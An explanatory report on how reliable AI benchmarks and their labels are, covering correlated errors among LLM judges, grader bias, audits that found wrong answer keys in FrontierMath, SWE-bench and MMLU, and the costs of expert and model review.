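*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All date from 2024 or 2025, and some were among the strongest of their time. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

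The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err on the same items. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent voters that would carry as much information. For *k* models with an average correlation of *r*:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With a correlation of 0.391, nine models therefore provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

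The majority label from the panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculates that the majority would have been right on about 94% if the models had made independent errors. All nine models gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if errors were independent. The Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

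The difficulty of the material may explain some of this. Only 179 of the 1,000 items had at least 80% agreement among the people, and many of the models' "errors" are therefore less common but reasonable readings. But even on those 179 items, the models provided only 2.67 effective votes, and they provided about two on a separate set of 1,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, where the right choice was less open to dispute.

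Kohli also estimates that panels of people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favours people because the estimate samples ten labels per item from the same pool that determines the correct label, so the majority of that pool is always right by this standard. The panels also consisted of ordinary annotators, and experts who share the same training could be less independent.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's study, the three most closely correlated pairs each came from two different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why accuracy often matters more than variety. If two labellers are wrong on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of yes-or-no items and their errors have correlation *r*, then:

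share both get wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Two labellers who are each wrong on 15% of items are both wrong on 2.3% of items if their errors are independent, and on 7.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the 7.2% to 5.6%. Reducing each labeller's error rate to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.39, lowers it to 4.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

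Stronger models should therefore share fewer errors, because they make fewer errors overall. But Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' errors became more correlated as the models improved, so the remaining errors may be harder to catch by comparing models.

### Unanimous wrong answers

A confidence filter based on agreement between runs can't remove an error that they all make. Wang and colleagues studied such errors by having Qwen3-8B answer each medical exam question eight times.

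| Question set | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 79.0% |

On MedQA, the eight runs were unanimous on 59% of the questions. A benchmark builder who kept only those questions would still have wrong answers to about one in seven of them. On MedXpertQA, the runs were unanimous on 29% of the questions, and the same filter would keep mostly wrong answers.

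These figures describe Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion parameters that is far weaker than the best models of 2026. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong varies even among models of that size. On MedQA, it was only 6.2% for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which was trained for medical reasoning. A frontier model would probably do much better on standard exam questions. The pattern across the four sets matters more for benchmark builders, because unanimity became less trustworthy as the questions became harder, and builders most need help with hard questions.

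Wang and colleagues also looked for a better filter. They retrieved medical documents that might contradict the unanimous answer and had the model answer again. Across the first three sets, the majority answer changed for 14.0–26.5% of the questions the model had got wrong and only 3.3–5.5% of those it had got right. Telling the model to argue against its answer without giving it new documents changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA. When they combined the retrieval test with a check of whether the eight explanations supported each other, they could keep 55% of the unanimous answers. This lowered the error rate from 13.4% to 9.0%, which is still too high for an answer key.

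### Graders that favour some systems

Random grading errors largely cancel out when a score covers many items, but adding items does not remove the bias from a grader that consistently prefers one system.

GDPval's automatic grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own responses. This explanation is plausible, but the effect of such a bias is hard to separate from the difficulty of judging the work. Capable models' work is hard to distinguish from a professional's, and the experts also agreed less with each other about it.

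Differences between graders don't always come from bias toward models in their own family. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared their medical model, built on the Swiss model Apertus, with Google's MedGemma. Their model won 41.4% of comparisons when Google's Gemma-4-31B was the judge, but only 28.9% when the judge was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Google's judge was therefore less favourable to Google's model than Alibaba's judge was. Excluding graders from the same family as the tested models removes one source of bias, but other differences between graders can be just as large.

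The choice of grader can also change how models rank. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) checked and cleaned Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics problems. They graded five models' answers to 4,181 of the problems twice, once with the benchmark's original grader, Omni-Judge, and once with GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini was the grader.

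Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. After excluding cases caused by faulty items, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. Most often it failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. For one problem, the answer key gave a sum of *n* terms and GPT-5 gave an equivalent short formula, *n*(*n* + 1)/3 rounded up. Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer wrong because the two expressions looked different.

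These mistakes changed the ranking because they affected some models more than others. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge's scores ranged from 12.0 points below GPT-5 mini's to 3.9 points above, depending on which model wrote the answers. For example, a model that often simplifies its answers would lose more marks than one that leaves them in the answer key's form.

A better grader can still make mistakes if the answer key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, but there are others, such as 9 and 2, for which *mn* − 1 is 17 and *m*² + *n*² is 85, a multiple of 17. GPT-5 gave the complete solution, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct.

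### Bias in human experts

Supporters of automatic grading can reply that experts are biased and inconsistent too. When two physicians independently graded the same responses for Hisada and colleagues, they agreed on only 75.6% of judgments, with a kappa of 0.51. GDPval's professional graders did not see which system had produced each piece of work, but they could have favoured a system they recognised. Patwardhan and colleagues note that graders might have guessed the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

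The reply is a good argument for replacing a single expert, but a weaker one for replacing a panel. Experts' preferences may offset each other unless they share a bias, while an automatic grader applies the same preferences to every response.

Consistency also has an advantage, because researchers can measure a consistent error and correct for it. Agnoli and colleagues used a small model to check whether web pages supported the statements that Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results, cited them for. It judged 47.1% of the statements supported. People then checked 100 statements. The model had recognized 76.1% of the supported ones (its *sensitivity*) and 90.9% of the unsupported ones (its *specificity*). The corrected rate is:

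(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 56.7%

Correcting the figure widened its 95% confidence interval from 46.1%–48.2% to 45.3%–68.6%, because the correction depends on only 100 human judgments. The correction also can't identify which individual labels are wrong. If the model's error rates differ between two systems, as Omni-Judge's probably did, applying one correction to both leaves the comparison biased.

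### Labels that current models can supply

Current models are most dependable when they compare a response with a reference that people have already settled. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected decisions that apply written rules to a case, such as whether a contract permits something. To label whether each response stated all the reasons its decision required, they had a model extract the response's claims without seeing the reference reasons, then used an ordinary program to compare the two. Three senior experts reviewed a balanced sample of responses, and their combined judgments matched the automatic labels on 87.08% of them.

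Zhao and colleagues also had eighteen existing evaluators judge the same quality without the reference. Among responses with correct decisions, the best evaluator rated a complete response above an incomplete one only 57.26% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pipeline and the evaluators had different information, so their results are not directly comparable, but they show that much of the task is specifying what a complete answer contains.

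A strong model is therefore usually good enough to decide whether a response matches a known answer or meets a specific yes-or-no criterion, if the builder has checked its labels against those of experts on a sample. These labels are suitable for average scores over many items and for comparisons between clearly different systems. A lead of one or two points is less convincing, especially if it changes with the grader.

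Models are less reliable at noticing problems that nobody has listed. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B check medical training questions and answers for faults a clinician might find. The models caught three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations (invented claims). These samples are very small, but a reviewer that misses half the factual errors isn't reliable enough to approve a benchmark for release.

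People also still have to decide what a benchmark should reward. Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 adapt HealthBench's criteria to Japanese healthcare. It handled routine changes well, such as replacing an emergency number, and physicians rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. But the physicians had to decide when to split a criterion and how many points it should be worth.

Writing the answer key for very hard questions is the riskiest use of a model labeller, unless a program can check each answer independently, for example by running code. Suppose a model writes an answer key in which 5% of the answers are wrong. If the same model then takes the test and repeats its answers, it scores 100%, while a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

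## What audits of finished benchmarks found

In 2026, auditors found many flawed items and wrong answer keys in several well-known benchmarks, including two in which experts had reviewed each item before release.

### How an audit works

Most audits follow the same steps:

1. Choose the items to check, either at random or because they look suspicious. The usual sign is that strong models fail them.
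2. Solve each item again without looking at the key, or inspect the item and its key together.
3. Have someone else confirm each suspected flaw.
4. Correct the item or remove it.
5. Score the models again.

A random sample gives a fair estimate of how common flaws are, but auditors spend most of their time on good items. If 5% of items are flawed, a random sample of 100 will contain about five flawed items. A sample of items that models fail usually contains more, as it did in Guo's ImageNet study, but its flaw rate doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark.

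Inspecting an item is much quicker than solving it again, but an auditor who can see the key may accept it because it looks reasonable. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) contains 1,500 questions about decisions in obstetrics and gynaecology, each based on a patient's records. Three resident physicians who had not helped to build the benchmark inspected the same 100 random items with the keys in view. Each judged one or two keys incorrect, and the paper estimates that fewer than 5% of keys across the benchmark are clearly wrong. This is a reasonable best guess, but the 95% confidence interval for 2 wrong keys in a sample of 100 extends to about 7%.

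Another medical audit found far more errors. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), an emergency physician checked the reference answers for 241 records and rated 44% fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. Many of the errors occurred because the software that produced the answers had mixed up drugs ordered during a hospital stay with drugs prescribed at discharge, and no answer about changes was fully correct. An auditor who finds a pattern like this can fix many items with one new rule.

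### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built it with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that other expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this to the error rate of ImageNet and promised more reviews and more rewards for people who reported errors.

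*Don't over update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that FrontierMath's first public sample problem made no sense as written. The problem's author replied that the statement did contain a nonsensical formula.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were right and began a full human review. The result, released on June 12, is in the changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

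| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final figure is about eight times the human estimate from 2024, and chance can't explain the gap. To find errors in 1 problem out of 20, the second reviewers must have checked roughly 20 problems or more. If 42% of the problems had errors, the chance of finding errors in at most one of 20 random problems would be about 1 in 3,500.

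The problems Epoch AI added after the first estimate probably don't explain the whole rise in estimated errors, though they may have had a higher error rate than the earlier ones. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a version from late November 2024 had 180 problems. If only 5% of those had errors, 81% of the 170 problems added later must have had them, which is hard to believe.

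The most likely explanation is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. Catching about one in eight would have given them a rate of 5% instead of 42%. Such a low detection rate is plausible for these problems. Being sure of an answer requires solving the problem, which can take days, and few people know the right field. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers looked at some of the hardest problems and said that they were not in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. A reviewer with less time can read the author's solution and judge whether the argument is sound, but may overlook a missing condition or a slip in the final calculation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical".

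The auditors of 2026 also had better models to help them check the answer keys. In November 2024 the best models solved less than 2% of the problems, so their answers were little use for finding wrong keys. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 of the corrected version. If 42 of 100 keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key, the answers of a model that solves 2% of the problems differ from about 99 keys. Of those, 42% are wrong, which is no better than choosing keys at random. For a model that solves 87%, the answers differ from about 50 keys, and 85% of those are wrong.

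The errors had a large effect on scores. The problems' designers aimed to give a guess less than a 1% chance of being right, so a wrong answer would almost never match a wrong key. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. Some errors were probably milder, since a model could sometimes work out what a faulty problem was meant to ask.

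### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, eighteen months after three developers had screened each item in the benchmark. The auditors chose the 138 of its 500 items that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each chosen item, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

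| Main flaw | Items | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details the task description doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check features the task description doesn't ask for | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

One of the items with wide tests concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the algebra library SymPy that finds whole numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that the function sometimes misses the answer 0. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should find numbers whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, that remainder is zero and 0 is a valid answer, but the function didn't return it.

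A model can fix this with a small change, but the programmer who originally repaired the function dealt with three bug reports at once and also made it work when *p* is not a prime number. The item's description comes from one report, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models repair the described bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two reports.

The 82 flawed items are 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the engineers did not review the other 362 items. If 5% of those were also flawed, the total would be about 100 items, or 20%. OpenAI considered the flawed items extremely difficult or impossible to solve, so a model that had not seen the hidden requirements in training and did not meet them by chance would score at most about 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one,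 SWE-Bench Pro.

An earlier audit, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), was much more reassuring, estimating that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 items that none of five leading systems had solved and found 14 of them (35%) invalid.

They reviewed only items that every system had failed, so flaws should have been more common than in OpenAI's sample. Their standard was also deliberately strict. For example, they rejected one item because its report mentioned only negative hours, while the tests also covered negative minutes.

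The number of reviewers may account for much of the difference. If each engineer notices 40% of flaws and their misses are independent, six engineers together notice 95%. A low error rate in an audit can therefore mean that the benchmark is good or that the auditors missed many of its flaws. To tell which, a project can plant known flaws among the items and count how many the auditors find.

### SWE-Bench Pro

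SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, based on each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two separate ways.

In one review, AI agents examined each task's code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, repeating this several times per task. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

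In the other, five trained software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis, and sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. They found that 249 tasks (34.1%) were broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

The engineers' judgments of what was wrong with a task overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. Such judgments are often debatable because a task can have several faults. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. This presumably refers to the 200 tasks that the agents had called broken, since the engineers cleared 37 of the 286.

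The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that accept incomplete work, which inflate scores. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The leading models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, the minimum is 56. A model can pass a broken task because the tests are too weak, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has seen the solution before.

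Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same review, and some of them are probably broken too. The engineers also reviewed only suspect tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers which ones they were would have addressed both problems.

### Precision and recall

An audit that starts from flags depends on how good the flags are, which takes two numbers to describe:

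precision = flagged items that really are flawed / all flagged items

recall = flawed items that were flagged / all flawed items

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder audited the test by running 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 of the questions. They looked for questions on which all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the answer key.

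There were 69 such questions. One was about how the purchase of a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. In the answer key, both fall. All 12 models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. If the system costs $1,000, consumption rises by $1,000 and net exports fall by $1,000, so GDP doesn't change.

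Yue and Vance settled 63 of the 69 cases and found that the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of these. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the second. Precision was therefore 100% among the settled cases, and would be 91% even if all six unsettled keys were right.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts re-annotate 5,700 MMLU questions for *Are We Done with MMLU?*. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, predates the audit and included corrections for 34 of the 63 wrong keys, so the 12 models' agreement can't have influenced those experts.

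Recall was much lower. The 12 models unanimously contradicted only 34 (40%) of the 85 keys in Yue and Vance's comparison that MMLU-Redux had corrected, so an auditor who relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51.

Recall is low because a single model that matches the wrong key prevents a flag. If each model contradicted a wrong key 93% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would do so for only 42% of wrong keys (0.93¹²). Flagging every key that at least ten models contradict would catch 95% of them under the same assumption, but raise more false alarms. Real models' answers are correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

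The overlap between the two reviews gives a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys, assuming that MMLU-Redux covered all 5,406 questions and that experts and models found errors independently. The models caught 34 of the 85 wrong keys the experts found, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 they found imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The two reviews together found 114 (85 + 29), which would leave about 44 still to find. By the same reasoning, the experts found about 54% of all wrong keys, since they caught 34 of the models' 63. The true total is probably higher, because obvious errors are easy for both people and models to catch, so the overlap exaggerates how thorough each review was.

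Guo's ImageNet data show how precision and recall pull against each other. An auditor can work out the recall of a flag from the share of all items that are flawed:

recall = precision × share of items flagged / share of items flawed

A single older classifier gets about 25% of the images wrong. If those images are flagged for review, 28% of them have wrong labels (the precision). Since 11.1% of all labels are wrong, the flagged images include 0.28 × 0.25 / 0.111 = 63% of the wrong labels (the recall). Flagging only images that all 66 classifiers get wrong selects 3.8% of the images, which raises precision to 61% but lowers recall to 21%.

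| Benchmark | What triggers a flag | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 12 models agree on another answer | 91–100% | 40% of known errors |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI's automatic filter | 70% (agents) or 87% (engineers) | Not measured |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3 often fails | 59% | Not measured |
| ImageNet | One classifier fails | 28% | 63% |
| ImageNet | All 66 classifiers fail | 61% | 21% |

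### When unanimous models are wrong

Precision is high on MMLU because the questions are fairly easy for current models. On harder material, models often share a wrong answer (see the previous section). Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 items has 30 wrong keys, and the models unanimously give a different answer from the key on 12 of them. If the models also agree on a wrong answer for 5% of the 970 good items, there are about 48 false alarms and precision is only 20%. This kind of flag would therefore be unreliable on the expert-level medical questions that Wang and colleagues used.

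*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) examined MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions, every readable answer from three models was the same option, which differed from the key. When two of these models both disagreed with the key, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Some of that agreement may come from wrong keys and some from shared mistakes, so Degtiarev and colleagues call the 134 questions candidates and leave human reviewers to decide whether the keys are wrong.

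They also describe a mistake in their own software that other auditors could easily repeat. An early version sometimes filled in a model's answer from the answer key, which made the model seem to agree with the key. After fixing this, they found eleven times as many unanimous conflicts.

### What selection by model failure misses

Auditors who check only the items that models fail will find answer keys that reject right answers, but they will miss most of the items on which models succeed for the wrong reasons.

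Weak tests are the clearest example, because models can pass a test that accepts incomplete code, and the item then never looks suspicious. All the main faults found in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified made items too hard, as one would expect from a sample of failures. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro also read the tests and the models' attempts, and that audit did find weak tests.

Memorized answers can also hide a flaw, because a model that has memorized a fix can pass even an unfair test. An auditor who reviews only the tasks that models fail would miss the flaw. For the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models to find out whether they had seen the tasks in training. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the exact fix.

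Finished benchmarks also contain some unanswerable questions. For *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, a practising physician read samples from four popular question sets. Some questions referred to a missing photograph, heart tracing or summary. One asked for the right blade angle in a dental procedure, but its options were just the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D", with no angles. A model would match the answer key on a quarter of such questions by guessing, and on all of them if it had memorized the key.

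Finally, comparing models' answers with the key cannot reveal mistakes that the models share with the person who wrote the key. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, found a similar problem in data labelling. Four models searched company reports for limits that lenders had placed on borrowers. Gun had other models read a sample of the reports in full. Of the reports in the sample that all four models had labelled as containing no such limit, about one in twenty did contain one. All 16 errors in the sample came from rules that the four models shared, such as which part of the report to read.

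Auditors can estimate how much an automatic checker missed by also checking a random sample of the items it did not flag. An audit in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) initially had manual labels only for flagged questions, so an expert checked another 100 claims without seeing the checker's results. The resulting estimate was imprecise, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

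The same method would work for SWE-Bench Pro. Suppose engineers reviewed 100 random tasks from the 445 unflagged ones and found 6 broken. The estimate would then be about 27 broken tasks among the 445 and 276 in total, or 38% of the benchmark. The filter would have caught 249 of those 276, a recall of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 95%. Reviewing the 100 tasks would take about a third as much work as the engineers' review of the 286 flagged tasks.

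Models that catch most of the wrong labels in one set of images may miss most of them in another. Guo had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge image labels and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. On ImageNet images that classifiers had failed on, the pair caught 68% of the wrong labels. Guo then tried them on ImageNet-A, a separate set of difficult photographs. A person who labelled 200 of these without seeing any model's output could decide on 140 and found 14 wrong labels, only one of which the two models had caught.

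### When corrections change rankings

Correcting an answer key changes a model's score if the model's answer matches either the old key or the new one. Corrections reverse the order of two models only if the lower-scoring model gains on the other by more than the gap between their scores.

Yue and Vance's corrections can't change the ranking of their 12 models. All 12 gave the same answer to each of the 69 questions, so each gains the same 61 marks, or 1.1 percentage points. Only wrong answer keys on questions where the models' answers differ could change the ranking, and a search for unanimous answers doesn't find those.

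A few corrections to a benchmark can favour particular models, as happened with FrontierMath. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grader, and regrading the old answers gave five configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models an extra mark. The other was in the problem statement, and when Epoch AI reran the stronger models, only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved the corrected version. Tier 4 has 48 private problems, so each mark adds about 2 percentage points, and the two corrections together gave these two configurations about 4 points over models that gained no marks. A much larger correction in June raised scores for all models, and Epoch AI reports that the rankings stayed similar.

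Rankings change most easily when many models have almost the same score. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), which uses patterns in models' answers to look for invalid questions, describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after revision. When most models solve nearly every valid question, the invalid ones can account for most of the differences between their scores.

An audit can also make one model look better than an equally good one if it checks only the items that the first model failed. Suppose a benchmark has 900 good items and 100 flawed ones. Models A and B each solve 720 of the good items, and each passes a different half of the flawed items by luck, so both score 77%. The auditors examine every item that A failed and remove the 50 flawed ones among them, all of which B had passed. On the remaining 950 items, A scores 81.1% and B 75.8%, although neither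 is better. Auditors can avoid this by examining items that any of several models failed, or by including items that the models passed.

The effect of an audit on scores also depends on how the auditors rescore the benchmark. Guo first corrected part of ImageNet-Hard by accepting additional right answers alongside the original ones, which raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then accepted only classes that people had found in each image, and left out images that contained none of the classes. The same model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. It gained marks on 26% of the images it had originally got wrong, but lost them on 13% of those it had originally got right, because its answers named something that wasn't in the image.

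## What expert review costs, and how experts and models can share the work

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each suspect item. Few benchmark builders can afford that much review for every item, so most have to decide how best to use experts' time and what a model can do instead.

### The parts of the cost

The cost of a published item includes more than its own reviews. The builder also has to recruit and train reviewers, review items that end up discarded, settle disagreements, and repair errors that turn up after release:

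cost per published item = *F*/*P* + (*w* + *rc* + *qd*)/*y* + *gR*

- *F* is the fixed cost of recruiting, testing and training reviewers and writing the guideline, and *P* is the number of published items.
- *w* is the cost of producing a candidate item, *r* is the number of reviews it gets, and *c* is the price of a review.
- *q* is the share of candidates that need adjudication, and *d* is the price of adjudicating one.
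- *y* is the yield, the share of candidates that the builder publishes.
- *g* is the share of published items that later need repair, and *R* is the cost of finding and repairing one.

Dividing the review cost per candidate item by the fraction of items kept gives the review cost per published item, including the cost of reviewing discarded items. For SWE-bench Verified, three developers reviewed each of 1,699 items, of which 500 were published. That makes 5,097 reviews, or about ten per published item.

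OpenAI has not published what the developers earned or how long they took. For illustration, suppose a review took an hour and each of the 93 developers spent ten hours on training and the entrance test. Suppose also their time cost $90 an hour, the average rate that Mercor, which recruits experts for AI work, lists for its contractors.

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Per published item |
|---|---|---|
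| Recruitment and training | 93 × 10 × $90 / 500 | $167 |
| Candidate items | Programmers had already written them | almost nothing |
| Reviews | 5,097 × $90 / 500 | $917 |
| Adjudication | None, because a fixed rule decided | $0 |
| The 2026 audit | 138 × 6 × $90 / 500 | $149 |

The total is about $1,230. If every candidate had been kept, the reviews would have cost $270 per item, so the discards more than tripled the review cost per item. The audit row covers only the engineers' first reviews, not the second team's checks of their findings or any repairs.

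Discarding items is much more expensive when each one costs a lot to produce, as in GDPval. At the same hourly rate, seven hours of professional work and five one-hour reviews would cost about $1,080 per task. If only 29% of tasks were kept, as in SWE-bench Verified, the cost would rise to about $3,670 per published task.

GDPval also has a large running cost, because its builder has to pay experts to grade every new model's work, whereas an answer key is paid for once. For the main results, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes over an hour, so testing one model takes roughly 2,000 expert hours, or about $180,000 at $90 an hour. Having experts rank several models' work together may save some of that time.

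### What experts and models charge

Expert pay varies enormously, even within a profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the hourly rates that recruitment platforms advertised in the four weeks to December 4, 2026. These are each platform's median rates:

| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
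| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

The gap exists partly because platforms hire in different countries. But even among law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median was $300 on one platform and $24 on another. Advertised rates exclude any fee the platform charges its client. Fortune (2026) found that Mercor's listings in January ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 an hour for finance experts.

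Academic projects often pay less. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal consultations, paid two reviewers with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. *MRMR* (2025), which tests how well models retrieve documents in specialist subjects, paid $7 an hour, about what teaching assistants at the annotators' universities earned. For *LabCompiler* (2026), a system that corrects laboratory instructions, Li, Zhou and colleagues paid biologists by the item.

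Model labels can cost far less than expert labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated the price of labelling opinions in text with a self-hosted model and with GPT-5.2 Pro. Two other projects used models to write whole items: *FinInteract* (2026), on ambiguous financial questions, and *MMBench-Live* (2026), on questions about images. Dividing their reported costs by their output gives these prices:

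| Source | Who did the work | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | Self-hosted model | One label | $0.0025 |
| *MMBench-Live* | Models | One new item | $0.005 |
| *FinInteract* | Models | One accepted item | $0.31 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | GPT-5.2 Pro | One label | $0.36 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | Three crowd workers | One text labelled by all three | £0.41 |
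| *LexPilot* | Two law graduates | One consultation reviewed by both | $0.56 |
| *MRMR* | Subject annotators | One question labelled and checked | $1.63 |
| Li and colleagues | Biologists with doctorates | One item reviewed | $5 |
| Li and colleagues | Subject experts | One real-world item corrected and kept | $10 |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | Academic staff and students | One annotation task from a paper | €88 |

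The expert prices differ mainly because the work takes different amounts of time. LexPilot's reviewers each reviewed 800 short consultations in 15 hours, or a little over a minute each. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €6,300 of staff time on 72 annotation tasks. At least two people labelled each task before the team settled any differences. The paper reports about 10 hours for professors and 50 for each of three junior ranks. If those are group totals, each task took about 2.2 hours of staff time on average. The cost also covers 20 papers that were later excluded.

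Rejected passages also add to the cost of using models. FinInteract spent about $0.155 on each passage suitable for an item and $0.02 on each one it rejected. Its average cost per passage implies about eight rejections for each acceptance, which doubles the cost per accepted passage to $0.31. The published figure excludes the cost of having people check 10–20% of the accepted items.

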